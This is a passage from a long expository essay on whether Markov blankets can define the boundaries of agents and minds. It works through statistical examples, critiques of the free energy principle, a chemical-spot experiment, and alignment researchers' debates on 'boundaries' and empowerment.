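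That repair depends on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose the noise in i and the noise in e were each spread evenly between −1 and 1. When their sum is at its maximum of 2, both must be 1 and their difference must be 0, so the sum and the difference are dependent. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that two linear mixtures that each contain both of two independent variables can be independent of each other only if both variables are Gaussian. With other kinds of noise, an observer can use the data to rule out every linear mixture and favour i and e themselves, so the observer has the most freedom to choose variables when the noise is Gaussian.

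### Lists that are too short or too long

Now suppose that dry weather hardens the ground, and that the man, who knows it has been dry, raises his estimate for that reason too. Call the weather c, and let it account for half of the noise variance in both i and e. Given b alone, i and e each have a variance of 0.36 and their covariance is 0.18, so their correlation is 0.5. Given both b and c, their correlation is 0. An observer who includes the weather finds a blanket consisting of b and c, but one who leaves it out can find no blanket among the remaining variables. The second observer also cannot tell from these correlations whether he has missed a common cause or whether the ground affects the man by some route that bypasses the man's palm.

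Listing everything is no remedy, because adding a variable can break a blanket too. Return to the original example and add the jolt f that the man feels when his foot lands, which depends on how far his estimate differs from the real ground: f = i − e plus noise of variance 0.28. Given b, the variance of f is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1. For someone who knows both b and f,

cov(i, e | b, f) = 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13,

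and the variance left in each is 0.36 − 0.13 = 0.23, so the correlation is about 0.56. The jolt is a common effect of the estimate and the ground, which makes the ground a co-parent of the estimate, as the doctor's hammer is of the motor command. The man's estimate now has a blanket that includes the ground itself.

### The nearest cause

The example has one variable between the ground and the man's estimate, but a finer description would have several. Suppose the firmness of the ground affects the force at the tip of the stick, which affects the pressure on the palm, which affects a nerve signal, which affects the estimate, with a correlation of 0.9 at each step.

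| Variable | Correlation with the ground | Correlation with the estimate | Correlation between ground and estimate, given this variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force at the tip | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Pressure on the palm | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Signal in the nerve | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0 |

All three screen perfectly, so the screening test cannot distinguish them. If the observer keeps only the middle row, the result is close to the original example.

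One possible rule is to count whichever cause lies closest to the inside as the boundary. Anderson objects in *Of Bayes and Bullets* (2017) that this rule leads to a regress, an argument that Bruineberg and colleagues borrowed for the knee-jerk reflex. He sees no way to stop at the retina or the fingertip, because there is always a closer cause, down to the ions at the last gate in a cell membrane. Each time the scientist refines the description, the boundary moves inwards and more of the body falls outside it.

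The regress presumably ends, since there are only finitely many molecules between a palm and a cortex, but it ends at a place nobody would call the edge of an agent. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the free energy principle is especially vulnerable to this problem, because it treats sensory states as the nearest causes and external states as causes further removed. They describe a later proposal by Friston and others to stop treating any observations as special. Every variable can then count as an observation of any other, much as a physicist might loosely say that an electron "observes" a proton. But "sensory" then no longer has anything to do with sensing, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that such a theory would have anything particular to say about minds.

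### Blankets within blankets

Another response is to accept all the blankets at once. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), Clark extends the hierarchy of cells, organs and body down to the compartments inside a cell and large molecules such as DNA, and up to the blankets that learning and technology create around a person with a smartphone or around a nation-state. Each gut microbe also has its own blanket.

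In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) say that a blanket at one scale does not exclude blankets nested inside it or around it. They contrast this with the "exclusion axiom" of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness on which only one grain of description can be the right one for a conscious system. Friston grants that no blanket is privileged and thinks the serious question is how one scale maps to the next. He suggests using the renormalisation group, a method from physics that replaces groups of parts with a few summary variables, rewrites the laws for those summaries, and repeats. Here, one would treat a cell with its blanket as a single particle, find blankets among those particles, and so on upwards.

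The Gaussian example shows that, at each step, summarising what is inside a cell does not damage its blanket, but summarising the blanket itself can, as with the sensor that averages two patches of skin. A system with perfect blankets around its cells may therefore have only leaky ones around its organs. Whether the summaries keep the screening has to be checked for each system.

Nesting also fails to single out the units that biologists care about. Bruineberg and colleagues note that half a cell has a blanket, just as the whole cell does. They quote a 2019 paper in which Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors write of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens* and say that further blankets extend out into the universe. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that if someone can place a blanket at any division in any model, the blanket is not what identifies those divisions. This objection is weaker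 against Clark, who never claims that one layer is the right one.

### Does space pick out the right variables?

One objection is that some choices of variables are more natural than others. The man's estimate is in his head and the firmness is in the ground, but their sum isn't in any one place. Physical influences are local, so on this view an observer should use variables that each describe one place and look for boundaries that enclose a region.

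This does exclude the sum and difference in the example, for a reason that comes from the system rather than the observer's taste. Nobody can change s by acting in one place without also changing d, but someone can harden the ground without changing the man's head.

But locality is not the only such principle, and others can conflict with it. If a weak spring connects two identical pendulums, they pass their swing back and forth, so neither moves independently. For small swings, however, the sum of their angles and the difference between them each oscillates at its own frequency, unaffected by the other. Physicists routinely describe the pendulums this way, although neither quantity belongs to a single pendulum. Looking for independent parts rather than local ones therefore divides the system into two modes of swinging instead of two pendulums.

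Requiring locality also doesn't stop the regress, because the tip, the palm and the nerve are all places, and each step between them is local. It doesn't settle the grain either, since an average over a square centimetre of skin is as local as an average over a square millimetre. The rule would exclude some of the larger systems in the hierarchy, such as a firm with offices in two cities, because its members do not occupy one region. But an objector could define nearness by who communicates with whom, which would readmit the firm and make the definition of "place" one more thing to choose.

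A physical barrier such as a membrane does not guarantee that a system's inside is screened off from its outside, as Aguilera and Buckley argue for systems with feedback. This is partly because the internal states depend on the system's past.

### One instant or a whole history

Suppose the man stands still and probes the same spot twice. The firmness e has variance 1, and the pressure at each moment equals e plus independent noise of variance 1. The man's estimate i is the average of the two pressures plus its own noise of variance 0.125.

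For an observer who knows only the second pressure, e still has a variance of 0.5. The man's estimate, i, includes the first pressure with a weight of ½. That pressure carries information about e, so the covariance between i and e is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining variance in i is also 0.5, so the correlation is 0.5. An observer who knows both pressures finds no correlation, because the estimate relates to the ground only through those pressures.

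So the palm is a blanket over its history but not at a single instant, because the man still remembers the first pressure after it has left his palm. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, see little reason to expect that the inside and outside of a system are independent given its sensory and active states at one moment, and often a reason to expect that they are not. Under mild assumptions, however, the two are independent given the whole history of those states. The history has to begin early enough, because if a friend described the pavement to the man yesterday, his estimate was already related to the ground before he first touched it.

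A whole history is an unwieldy boundary, but it can often be shortened. In the example, the sum of the two pressures screens as well as the pair, since different pairs with the same sum lead to the same predictions. In *Causal Blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) shorten the past systematically. They treat two pasts as the same "causal state" whenever both give identical probabilities for what comes next, which is the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all their predictive power. This gives a principled way to decide how finely to describe the past, once someone has chosen what to predict. They warn that the states are guaranteed to show what would happen under different circumstances only if the observer sees the whole system. If something is unobserved, like the missing weather, the states are only the best available predictors.

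The man's palm does not store the sum of the two pressures. If the sum exists at all at the second moment, it is in his nervous system. An observer who requires a blanket at each instant therefore has to move it inwards to include some of the man's memory, while one who lets the blanket include past states can leave it at the skin.

### Where the mind ends

Philosophers have used these movable boundaries in an old dispute about whether the mind stops at the head. Hohwy thinks blankets settle it in favour of a strict limit. His 2016 paper, which Clark quotes, places the start of the mind where sensory input arrives, including input about the body's posture and organs. The mind ends where the brain's predictions about movement leave for the muscles, mainly in the spinal cord. On this view, a person's hands lie outside the mind. The brain must infer everything beyond the blanket as a hidden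 cause, so it could not detect a demon who supplied the same input by other means.

Hohwy also objects to counting notebooks and smartphones as parts of a mind. If the notebook is inside, he says, there is one boundary around the brain and another around the brain with its notebook, and so two overlapping agents instead of one person. Clark answers that a person is not identical with what lies inside any fixed boundary. A blind man's cane helps to set the limits of his evidence while he uses it, and becomes an external object when he loses it. Clark compares people to insects that undergo metamorphosis. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes eat, move and behave differently, and no single blanket lasts through every stage, but they are one animal, which Clark identifies with the whole process.

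Where the boundary falls can also depend on the time span considered. Hohwy concedes that a man with a gun may briefly form a single system with it, but expects that over the long run the system that keeps itself going will be the ordinary biological organism. Clark objects that even the organism has no constant boundary over a lifetime, and that learning to use tools is part of normal human development. He imagines someone who gains infrared vision. Hardly anyone but a surgeon would see a boundary between an implanted lens and the nerve, but most people would see one between the wearer and a pair of infrared glasses, although the signals might be the same. Clark concludes that the choice among blankets depends on what one wants to explain.

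He also shows that the vocabulary of blankets adds little on its own. In a 2010 experiment, people with faces partly immobilised by Botox took longer to read sentences about emotional events. One can ask whether facial movements are part of understanding such a sentence or only an input to it. Asking whether the face lies inside the blanket that bounds the mind only restates this question, because the face is inside some blankets and outside others.

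Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein are more hopeful. They start from the common idea that perception and action form the mind's edge, and use blankets to make it precise. The resulting boundary has several nested layers and sometimes includes objects in a person's surroundings. They claim that this gives a criterion for what belongs to a mind without assuming the answer in advance. An opponent can raise the familiar worry about bloat. If coupling through perception and action makes a notebook part of the mind, it is hard to see what excludes the library or the internet.

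The arithmetic supports Clark over Hohwy on one point, that screening cannot single out the sensory receptors from the other links in the chain. It doesn't show that the notebook is part of the mind, because some blankets enclose the notebook and others exclude it. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, go further than Bruineberg and colleagues and deny that either inferential or ontological blankets can resolve the dispute.

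Facchin identifies a problem with using Markov blankets to settle whether the mind is internal. If the blanket encloses everything that makes up a mind, and "internal" means inside the blanket, then the mind is internal by definition. Hohwy's side is then right, but only trivially, because the notebook could be internal too. The original dispute was partly about facts, such as whether any device outside the body can do what brain processes do well enough to stand in for them. Someone would have to find or build such a device to know.

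## Can a blanket be found in a physical system?

In *Life as we know it*, Friston argued that blankets, including those of living things, arise from physics rather than from a modeller's list of variables. Where forces act only over short distances, things that are far apart cannot affect each other directly. The inside of a cell, for example, can affect the surrounding fluid only through the membrane, so someone who knew the exact state of the membrane should learn nothing more about the inside by studying the fluid. If this argument worked, blankets would exist wherever interactions are local, and an observer would only have to find them.

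The argument for finding a blanket in a physical system is weakest where it infers conditional independence from the absence of a direct link. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that work on the principle has used both properties to define a blanket. Friston's 2013 paper requires that the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, while later papers require that they are conditionally independent. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai proved that neither property implies the other.

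### Missing links and leftover correlations

A linear stochastic system shows why most simply. In such a system, each variable drifts back towards zero while linked variables push it and random noise disturbs it. Eventually the system reaches a steady state, in which the probabilities of its states stop changing and follow a Gaussian distribution.

Let i, b and e again stand for the inside, the blanket and the outside, and let b push each of the others with strength c:

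di/dt = −i + c × b + noise

db/dt = −b + noise

de/dt = −e + c × b + noise.

Suppose the noise is just strong enough to give each variable a variance of 1 if nothing else pushes it. Then, in the steady state, b has a covariance of c/2 with i and with e, while i and e have a covariance of c²/2 with each other. For someone who knows the present value of b, the covariance that remains is

cov(i, e | b) = c²/2 − (c/2)² = c²/4.

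When c is 1, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. Although i and e never interact directly, both depend on earlier values of b, which cannot be determined from its present value. A correlation arises for the same reason when the man probes the same spot of pavement twice.

Other arrangements leave other amounts. In all four systems below, i and e have no direct link.

| How the links run (each of strength 0.5) | Correlation between i and e, given the present b |
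|---|---|
| b pushes i and e | 0.06 |
| i and e push b | −0.05 |
| i pushes b, and b pushes e | −0.003 |
| i and b push each other, and so do b and e | 0 |

When i and e both push b, b is their common effect, and knowing a common effect makes its causes dependent, as with the doctor's hammer and the motor command. In the last row, the dependences left by the common cause and the common effect have opposite signs and cancel exactly. This happens in any linear system whose variables all receive equal, independent noise, provided that any two variables push each other equally. In such a system, a missing link guarantees conditional independence.

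Biehl and his co-authors give a counterexample with four variables: an outside, a sensory variable, an active variable and an inside. The links have strength −2/3, and none runs directly between the inside and the outside, but the two still have a correlation of about 0.15 given both blanket variables. In another of their examples, weak direct links, of strength about −0.08, connect the inside and the outside, yet the two are exactly independent given the blanket. An observer who finds a perfect blanket in the data therefore can't conclude that the inside and the outside have no direct links.

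### How special are the systems that qualify?

Counterexamples would not matter much if they were rare. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied how often the conditions hold in linear stochastic systems with weak links. They chose these systems because exact calculation is possible, and because they thought a principle that fails in them would be unlikely to hold in more complicated ones.

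They found that blankets exist as long as products of two link strengths are small enough to ignore. Otherwise, the inside and the outside become dependent. The size of this dependence is a quarter of a sum over the blanket variables, where each term is the variable's push on the outside times its push on the inside. In the example above, the sum has a single term, c × c.

The result is less damaging for someone who accepts approximate blankets. If c is 0.1, the leftover correlation is only 0.0025, far below the threshold of 0.1 used earlier. It reaches 0.1 when c is about two-thirds, meaning b pushes i about two-thirds as strongly as i decays. A weakly linked system has a good approximate blanket, but an organism depends heavily on its own membrane and senses, so weak links are probably not a good model of one.

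In some systems, the leftover appears only at higher orders. This happens in a circular loop, where the outside affects the sensory variables, these affect the inside, the inside affects the active variables, and these affect the outside. It also happens when the links between the groups are symmetric but some links within a group are not. There is no leftover only if every link in the system is symmetric. Aguilera and colleagues doubt that symmetric links describe living things, which typically sense and act in one direction at a time.

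The free energy principle needs more than a blanket, and its other requirement pushes even harder towards symmetry. The theory splits the average motion of a system into two parts:

f = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ,

where ℑ is minus the logarithm of a state's probability and Γ is the strength of the noise. The part with Γ moves the system towards more probable states. The part with Q, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, as water circles a plughole while it drains. To interpret the inside as inferring the outside, Friston's derivation assumes that no such circulation links the groups. Aguilera and colleagues calculated that, even with very weak links, this requires every link between groups to be symmetric.

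Biehl and colleagues reached a related conclusion. If no direct links connect inside and outside, and no circulation connects either of them to the blanket, then sensory variables cannot directly affect the inside and active variables cannot directly affect the outside. The groups form a chain of outside, sensory, active and inside, which makes it questionable to call the middle two groups "sensory" and "active". This is awkward for a theory of agents because the clearest cases of sensing are asymmetric. For example, light from a tree changes the eye, but the eye barely affects the tree.

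### The replies

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that Biehl and colleagues' observations were all interesting, that some were correct and that none confounded the principle. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Dalton Sakthivadivel objects to how Aguilera and colleagues read the principle. He calls the view that physical systems generally lack circulating links one "not completely faithful" reading of it.

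Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, concede more and explain more. They agree that missing links do not guarantee a blanket, and they work out exactly what else is necessary. If circulation occurs only within the outside and sensory variables, and within the inside and active variables, then the inside and the outside are conditionally independent exactly when

Q_es × H_si = 0.

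Q_es is the circulation between the outside and the sensory variables, and H_si shows which sensory variables remain statistically linked to the inside when everything else is known. In the three-variable example, where b is the sensory variable, both factors are about c/2 in size when c is small, and their product is the leftover c²/4.

In a large system, both factors are tables of numbers, and Heins and Da Costa expect most entries to be zero if interactions are local. If the nonzero entries are scattered at random, they will rarely be multiplied by each other, so the product probably vanishes and the blanket holds. Heins and Da Costa admit that this depends on what one assumes about the typical system, and they leave checking realistic models to future work. For nonlinear systems, they must also assume that the circulation between two variables does not depend on a third.

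The assumption that nonzero entries are scattered at random favours their conclusion. In a thin membrane, these entries are not scattered, because the same patch of membrane touches one part of the inside and one part of the outside. Locality makes most products zero, but the nonzero ones are at the boundary. A thicker blanket would help, since its outer layer could touch the outside and its inner layer the inside.

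Another solution is to condition on whole histories, as Virgo and colleagues do. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that systems in which i and e interact only through b rarely have blankets in their steady state. But if we know the full path of b, we can treat it as a known force acting on two separate systems, so the paths of i and e are independent. This removes the leftover dependence between i and e that arises when b pushes both.

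The argument also needs an unstated condition, that no single blanket variable is pushed from both sides. If i and e both push b, then b's path reveals their combined push, so anyone who also learns i's share can work out e's, and the paths of i and e are not independent given b's. The usual division into sensory variables, which the inside does not push, and active variables, which the outside does not push, meets this condition. Whether a real boundary divides this way is an empirical question.

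### An experiment with chemical spots

John Pearson, who in 1993 described a chemical model whose spots grow and divide, has now used it to look for blankets. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, a preprint from October, simulates two chemicals on a square surface. The substrate, with concentration u, flows in everywhere. The activator, with concentration v, uses up substrate to make more of itself and decays:

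∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v.

The D terms describe diffusion, F the supply of substrate and k the extra decay of the activator. With suitable values, the activator gathers into spots that take in substrate, stretch and divide. Where the spots are crowded, they compete for substrate and die. Every influence in the model is local and the spots behave somewhat like organisms, so they are a reasonable place to look for the blankets that short-range coupling is supposed to create.

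The equations contain no spots, so Pearson had to decide where each one ends. He outlined them in four steps.

1. He used a standard method (Otsu's) to choose a cutoff for the activator in each frame, and counted everything above it as spot.
2. He marked the local peaks of activator, at least 24 pixels apart, as the cores of separate spots.
3. He treated each spot as a bowl with its peak at the bottom, filled all the bowls at the same rate, and drew a line wherever the water from two bowls met.
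4. He merged touching regions that overlapped too much, because the third step can cut one spot in two.

For each spot, Pearson took the average activator level in its core as the inside, and the average in a ring 24 pixels wide around it as the outside. The blanket was the net flux of each chemical across the spot's outline by diffusion. He analysed 96,315 outlines from 500 snapshots of one long simulation, and checked the results on 2,500 shorter simulations.

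He measured dependence by mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. Unlike correlation, it detects nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. The unit here is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.37 share about 0.075 nats.

| What the observer knows | Dependence between inside and outside | Equivalent Gaussian correlation |
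|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats | 0.37 |
| Flux across the outline | 0.130 nats | 0.48 |
| Concentrations at the outline | 0.061 nats | 0.34 |

Knowing the flux therefore made the inside and the outside about 73% more dependent, and the increase appeared in all 20 of his random subsamples. In a separate test that detects only straight-line relationships, however, flux removed about 38% of the variance that the two sides shared. Neither test showed anything close to complete screening. When Pearson outlined the spots with a fixed cutoff instead, flux again raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

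The increase arises because flux is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables. Chemicals diffuse from high concentration to low, so the flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Suppose the flux, in invented units, equals the inside concentration minus the outside one. Someone who knows only that the inside concentration is 5 may know little about the outside one, but if they also learn that the flux is 2, they can work out that the outside concentration is 3. The jolt in the man's foot had the same effect, because it depended on the difference between his estimate and the ground.

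The concentration at the outline fits Friston's argument better, because it is a state of the boundary through which the two sides affect each other. Conditioning on it lowered the dependence by only about a fifth. Pearson then widened the boundary by conditioning on the flux and on a band of the surrounding field, summarised by three averages for each chemical. He measured the dependence between the spot's core and the ring just beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of similar size where there was no spot.

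| Width of the band, in pixels | Spots | Empty disks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flux only) | 0.173 nats | 0.217 nats |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| 24 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

Negative values are noise in the estimate. The starting value is 0.173 nats rather than 0.130 because Pearson calculated the outside differently in this test, so the band's effect should be judged against 0.173. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, so a band roughly one radius thick screens its core from everything farther away. The same band also screens an empty disk, for which a thinner one is enough. Pearson therefore attributes the screening to the field, as expected of anything that spreads by diffusion, and only about the last 8 pixels of dependence to the spots.

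The negative result is more secure than the positive one. Averaging the inside and the outside can hide a dependence between them but cannot create one, so the full inside and outside are at least as dependent as their averages, given the same record of the boundary. Finding almost no dependence between the two averages, given a band, is therefore weaker evidence that the band fully screens one side from the other.

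The record of the boundary is also crude, with only two numbers for a whole outline. As with the man's palm, recording a blanket too coarsely can make it leak, and concentrations measured point by point around the outline might screen better. Pearson also notes that he tested single instants rather than histories, and that his equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's argument assumes some. He has shown only that a thin boundary fails with the records he tried, in one model with one set of values.

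### The Markov blanket trick

The empty disks bear on a 2021 objection by Vicente Raja and colleagues, who called it "the Markov blanket trick". As Pearson summarises it, one can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then redescribe the system's behaviour as inference, which makes the claims of the free energy principle hard to falsify.

Pearson kept flux as his blanket throughout, to avoid the trick of switching to whichever variable screened best. In reply to Raja and colleagues, he distinguishes two meanings of "blanket". In the loose sense, it is any boundary of a lasting thing that exchanges material with its surroundings, so the spots have one trivially and no experiment could show otherwise. The strict sense requires conditional independence, which can fail, and did for the thin boundaries he tested. Proponents can make their claim falsifiable by adopting the strict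 meaning, but then they have to give up the idea that short-range coupling is enough for a blanket.

They could also settle for approximate blankets. Sakthivadivel wrote a paper in 2022 on "weak" blankets in systems with many variables and few links. Beck and Ramstead cite it, and work by Heins and Da Costa, for conditions that guarantee blankets at steady state. Pearson says his spots qualify as approximate cases if the blanket is the band, where the leftover information is below 0.01 nats, but not if it is the outline. However, the band also surrounds empty space.

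He also tested the second step, the redescription as inference. He built a statistical model in which a spot's core encodes a guess about its surroundings, and used it to calculate the spot's free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as he had originally expected of something that performs inference. But a much simpler measure, the difference between the spot's profile and the average spot's, followed nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The two chemical equations contain no term for a guess or its accuracy. Pearson argues that a good fit is evidence of inference only if the fit could have been bad, and that a flexible model will fit almost any smooth system.

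### Agents that move

The spots drift by only about 3% of their radius in the time the chemistry takes to settle. Animals move much more, and where they go depends on what they sense. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, published an argument against treating agents' boundaries as Markov blankets and credited it to Sam Eisenstat.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* makes the argument with a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it sees. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables, chosen before anyone knows which way the grasshopper will go. If the set encloses both landing places, it also contains empty air. If it leaves out either one, the grasshopper may land outside it, so no fixed set contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else.

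Learning which way the grasshopper went does not help, because screening depends on the model's probabilities before anyone knows the values. One could add a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but Demski objected that anyone who can do this has already located the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable given which two other chunks of the world are independent, even if it is not a set of variables in the original model but a function of many variables. Skin temperature, for example, depends on what is happening in different regions at different times, but it has a definite value at each moment.

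Wentworth expected Demski to object that this still presupposes knowing where the agent is, and he thought the objection was basically correct against the simplest version of the idea. Demski instead pointed out that one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He added a note to his original post saying that the argument had wrongly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model, and he withdrew his endorsement.

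He still thought something had been lost. In a causal model, one can ask what affects a variable and what it affects, and so which parts of a boundary are inputs and which are outputs. A variable like the temperature at the skin, wherever the skin happens to be, has no place in the causal model, so these questions have no automatic answer. After this exchange, the claim that moving agents can have blankets still stands, but finding a blanket now means searching through all functions of the variables instead of all sets of them. Some of those functions, like the mixtures of the man's estimate and the ground, won't describe anything people would call an agent.

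Andrew Critch's definition of a living thing's boundary, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, keeps the causal direction and gives up exactness. He divides the state of the whole world into an environment, a passive boundary that lets influence in, an active boundary that lets it out, and an interior that he calls the viscera. The parts need not occupy distinct regions of space, so they can follow a moving animal. He then measures two kinds of leak from one time step to the next:

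- Infiltration is the information that the present environment carries about the next state of the viscera and the active boundary, for someone who already knows the present viscera and both boundaries.
- Exfiltration is the information that the present viscera carry about the next state of the environment and the passive boundary, for someone who already knows the present environment and both boundaries.

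The boundary is perfect if infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. This condition is about direct influence, so Critch's "approximate directed Markov blanket" can disagree with an ordinary Markov blanket. If b pushes both i and e, nothing infiltrates over a short enough step, but i and e remain correlated given b. In the second example by Biehl and colleagues, weak direct links happen to cancel that correlation, so the ordinary blanket is perfect even though there is infiltration.

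Critch adds that the system must make decisions that maintain its own boundary. His decision rule predicts the next viscera and actions without direct access to the environment, and it can be perfectly accurate only if there is no infiltration. He hopes that boundaries will have a "relatively" objective meaning, because any two observers can agree on what information and causation are.

Observers would also have to agree on how to divide the world and how to combine leaks over time, for which Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. Someone who has one operation in fifty years has a tiny average infiltration but a large maximum, so an observer who uses the maximum might conclude that the person lost their boundary during the operation.

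### Letting an algorithm draw the boundary

Critch's definition gives a way to check a proposed boundary but not to find one. Beck and Ramstead try to automate the search. They agree with critics that having a blanket is not enough to make something an object, since every element has a blanket at every moment. They say a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system in two. The search is also hard because the number of candidate blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. Even finding blankets that never move is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

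Beck and Ramstead were also answering a version of the problem of motion. Critics, including Raja and colleagues, had argued that a flame can't have a Markov blanket because its matter is constantly changing. Beck and Ramstead think a blanket can be made of changing matter, although the free energy literature usually treats blankets as fixed. Their algorithm labels every observed element at every moment as environment, boundary or interior, and an element's label can change. As a flame moves along a fuse, a point on the fuse can go from environment to boundary to interior, then back to boundary and environment.

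The statistical model behind the algorithm has two layers. A few hidden variables summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the interior (z) as wholes. They change over time according to

(s′, b′, z′) = A (s, b, z) + constant + noise,

where A is a matrix of link strengths with zeros wherever s would affect z directly, or z would affect s. Each observed element depends on only one of the three summaries, and its current label determines which. A label cannot jump from environment to interior without passing through the boundary.

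To fit the model, the algorithm starts from a guess, then repeatedly estimates the labels given the summaries, estimates the summaries given the labels, and updates the link strengths and other parameters. It is designed to raise a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. Because the result depends on the starting guess, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the highest score. They tried it on four simulations.

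In Newton's cradle, five balls hang in a row, and when the ball at one end strikes the others, the one at the far end swings out. The data were the balls' movements. An older method, which looks for a fixed blanket based on the forces between the balls, always picked out a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. In this solution, the boundary was empty except during collisions. The second most common solution made the stationary balls the boundary, with the ball on one side as the object and the ball on the other side as the environment. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the cradle both ways.

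For the burning fuse, the algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along 200 simulated fuses. It labelled the flame as the object and the flame's front and back edges as the boundary. When one flame went out, the object disappeared. In some runs, the algorithm labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but those runs had lower scores. Surprisingly, the summary of the environment tracked the flame's position better than the summary of the flame's interior did.

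In the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system, a single point circles in one region for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" while it crossed. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a change of phase. The labels divide the point's history sensibly, but they do not separate a thing from its surroundings.

In the last test, simulated particles gathered into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects but used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are the same structure at different times, so the count depends on whether a membrane that changes shape is treated as a new object. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

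Beck and Ramstead write that their approach removes the need for the user to specify arbitrary boundaries. This is true of the boundary, since nobody told the algorithm which balls were moving or where the flame was. But the user still chooses what to measure, how many objects to allow, how many numbers may summarise each object and how many ways an element may relate to its summary. In their tests, Beck and Ramstead also assumed linear dynamics, which they say makes the algorithm unreliable for prediction. If they had measured only the oxidiser along the fuse, or had allowed one object in the cell instead of eleven, the highest-scoring labels might have been different.

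Beck and Ramstead use parsimony to choose among the remaining possibilities. The best labels give the simplest accurate account of the whole system, and Beck and Ramstead do not claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. They compare the label "proton", which is useful because it helps predict how a particle will behave. This is close to the standard of predictive power that Abel and colleagues suggest for choosing a frame. Parsimony also constrains the observer, as the lower scores for the burned part of the fuse show. But how simple an account is depends on the variables used to write it and the prior probabilities assigned to different models.

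The algorithm also can't show that a system has a blanket, because the zeros in A are built in, so it will return the best division with a blanket between the summaries whatever data it receives. Beck and Ramstead compare runs of this model with each other. To find out whether a blanket is there, they would have to compare the model with one that allows direct links between the interior and the environment, and check whether the data support the zeros. Pearson's spots would be a good test case, since he has already measured how much dependence a thin boundary leaves.

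## What does "the self is what it controls" leave the modeller to choose?

A Markov blanket has to screen the inside from the outside, and the outlines of Pearson's spots do this poorly. The control definition doesn't require screening, so a stick can be part of the man who holds it no matter how many correlations cross his palm, as long as he can reliably put the tip where he wants it. The definition does need a measure of control and something for the control to start from.

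### Four versions

In *The Origins of Selves*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989) argues that a living thing that preserves itself has to draw a boundary, because trying to preserve the whole world would waste its effort. He describes the simplest self as an organisation that tends to "distinguish, control and preserve portions of the world". To a first approximation, he defines its boundary with the slogan "You are what you control and care for."

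This boundary often departs from the skin. A hermit crab's borrowed shell is inside its boundary, just as a snail's home-grown shell is inside the snail's. Dennett also includes the beaver's dam, because the beaver's survival depends on it. People redraw their own boundaries from day to day. A keen driver who says "I'm not cornering well" because his tyres are bald has extended himself to include the car. Someone who disowns his own words as not "the real me talking" has made himself smaller. Dennett warns that shrinking has moral consequences, a point he had made in *Elbow Room* (1984): "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything."

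The word "care" excludes some things that control alone would include. For example, a man decides whether the beetle under his shoe lives, but nothing about him works to preserve it. Dennett says every word of the slogan needs refining, but he deliberately leaves it as it is.

Sutton and Barto's rule drops the caring and makes the control absolute, so that even a person's muscles fall outside.

Empowerment turns control into a number. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, restate their definition. An agent carries out a sequence of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and then receives an observation, Oₙ. Its empowerment is

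max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ),

where I is mutual information and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the sequence at random. This is a channel capacity, a concept from the theory of communication. It is as if the agent were sending a message through the world to its own later senses, and empowerment is the most information that could get through. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one, because the full car can bring about more outcomes. Empowerment is a quantity and doesn't draw an edge by itself. To get a boundary from it, someone has to add a rule, such as "the self includes everything over which the capacity exceeds some threshold".

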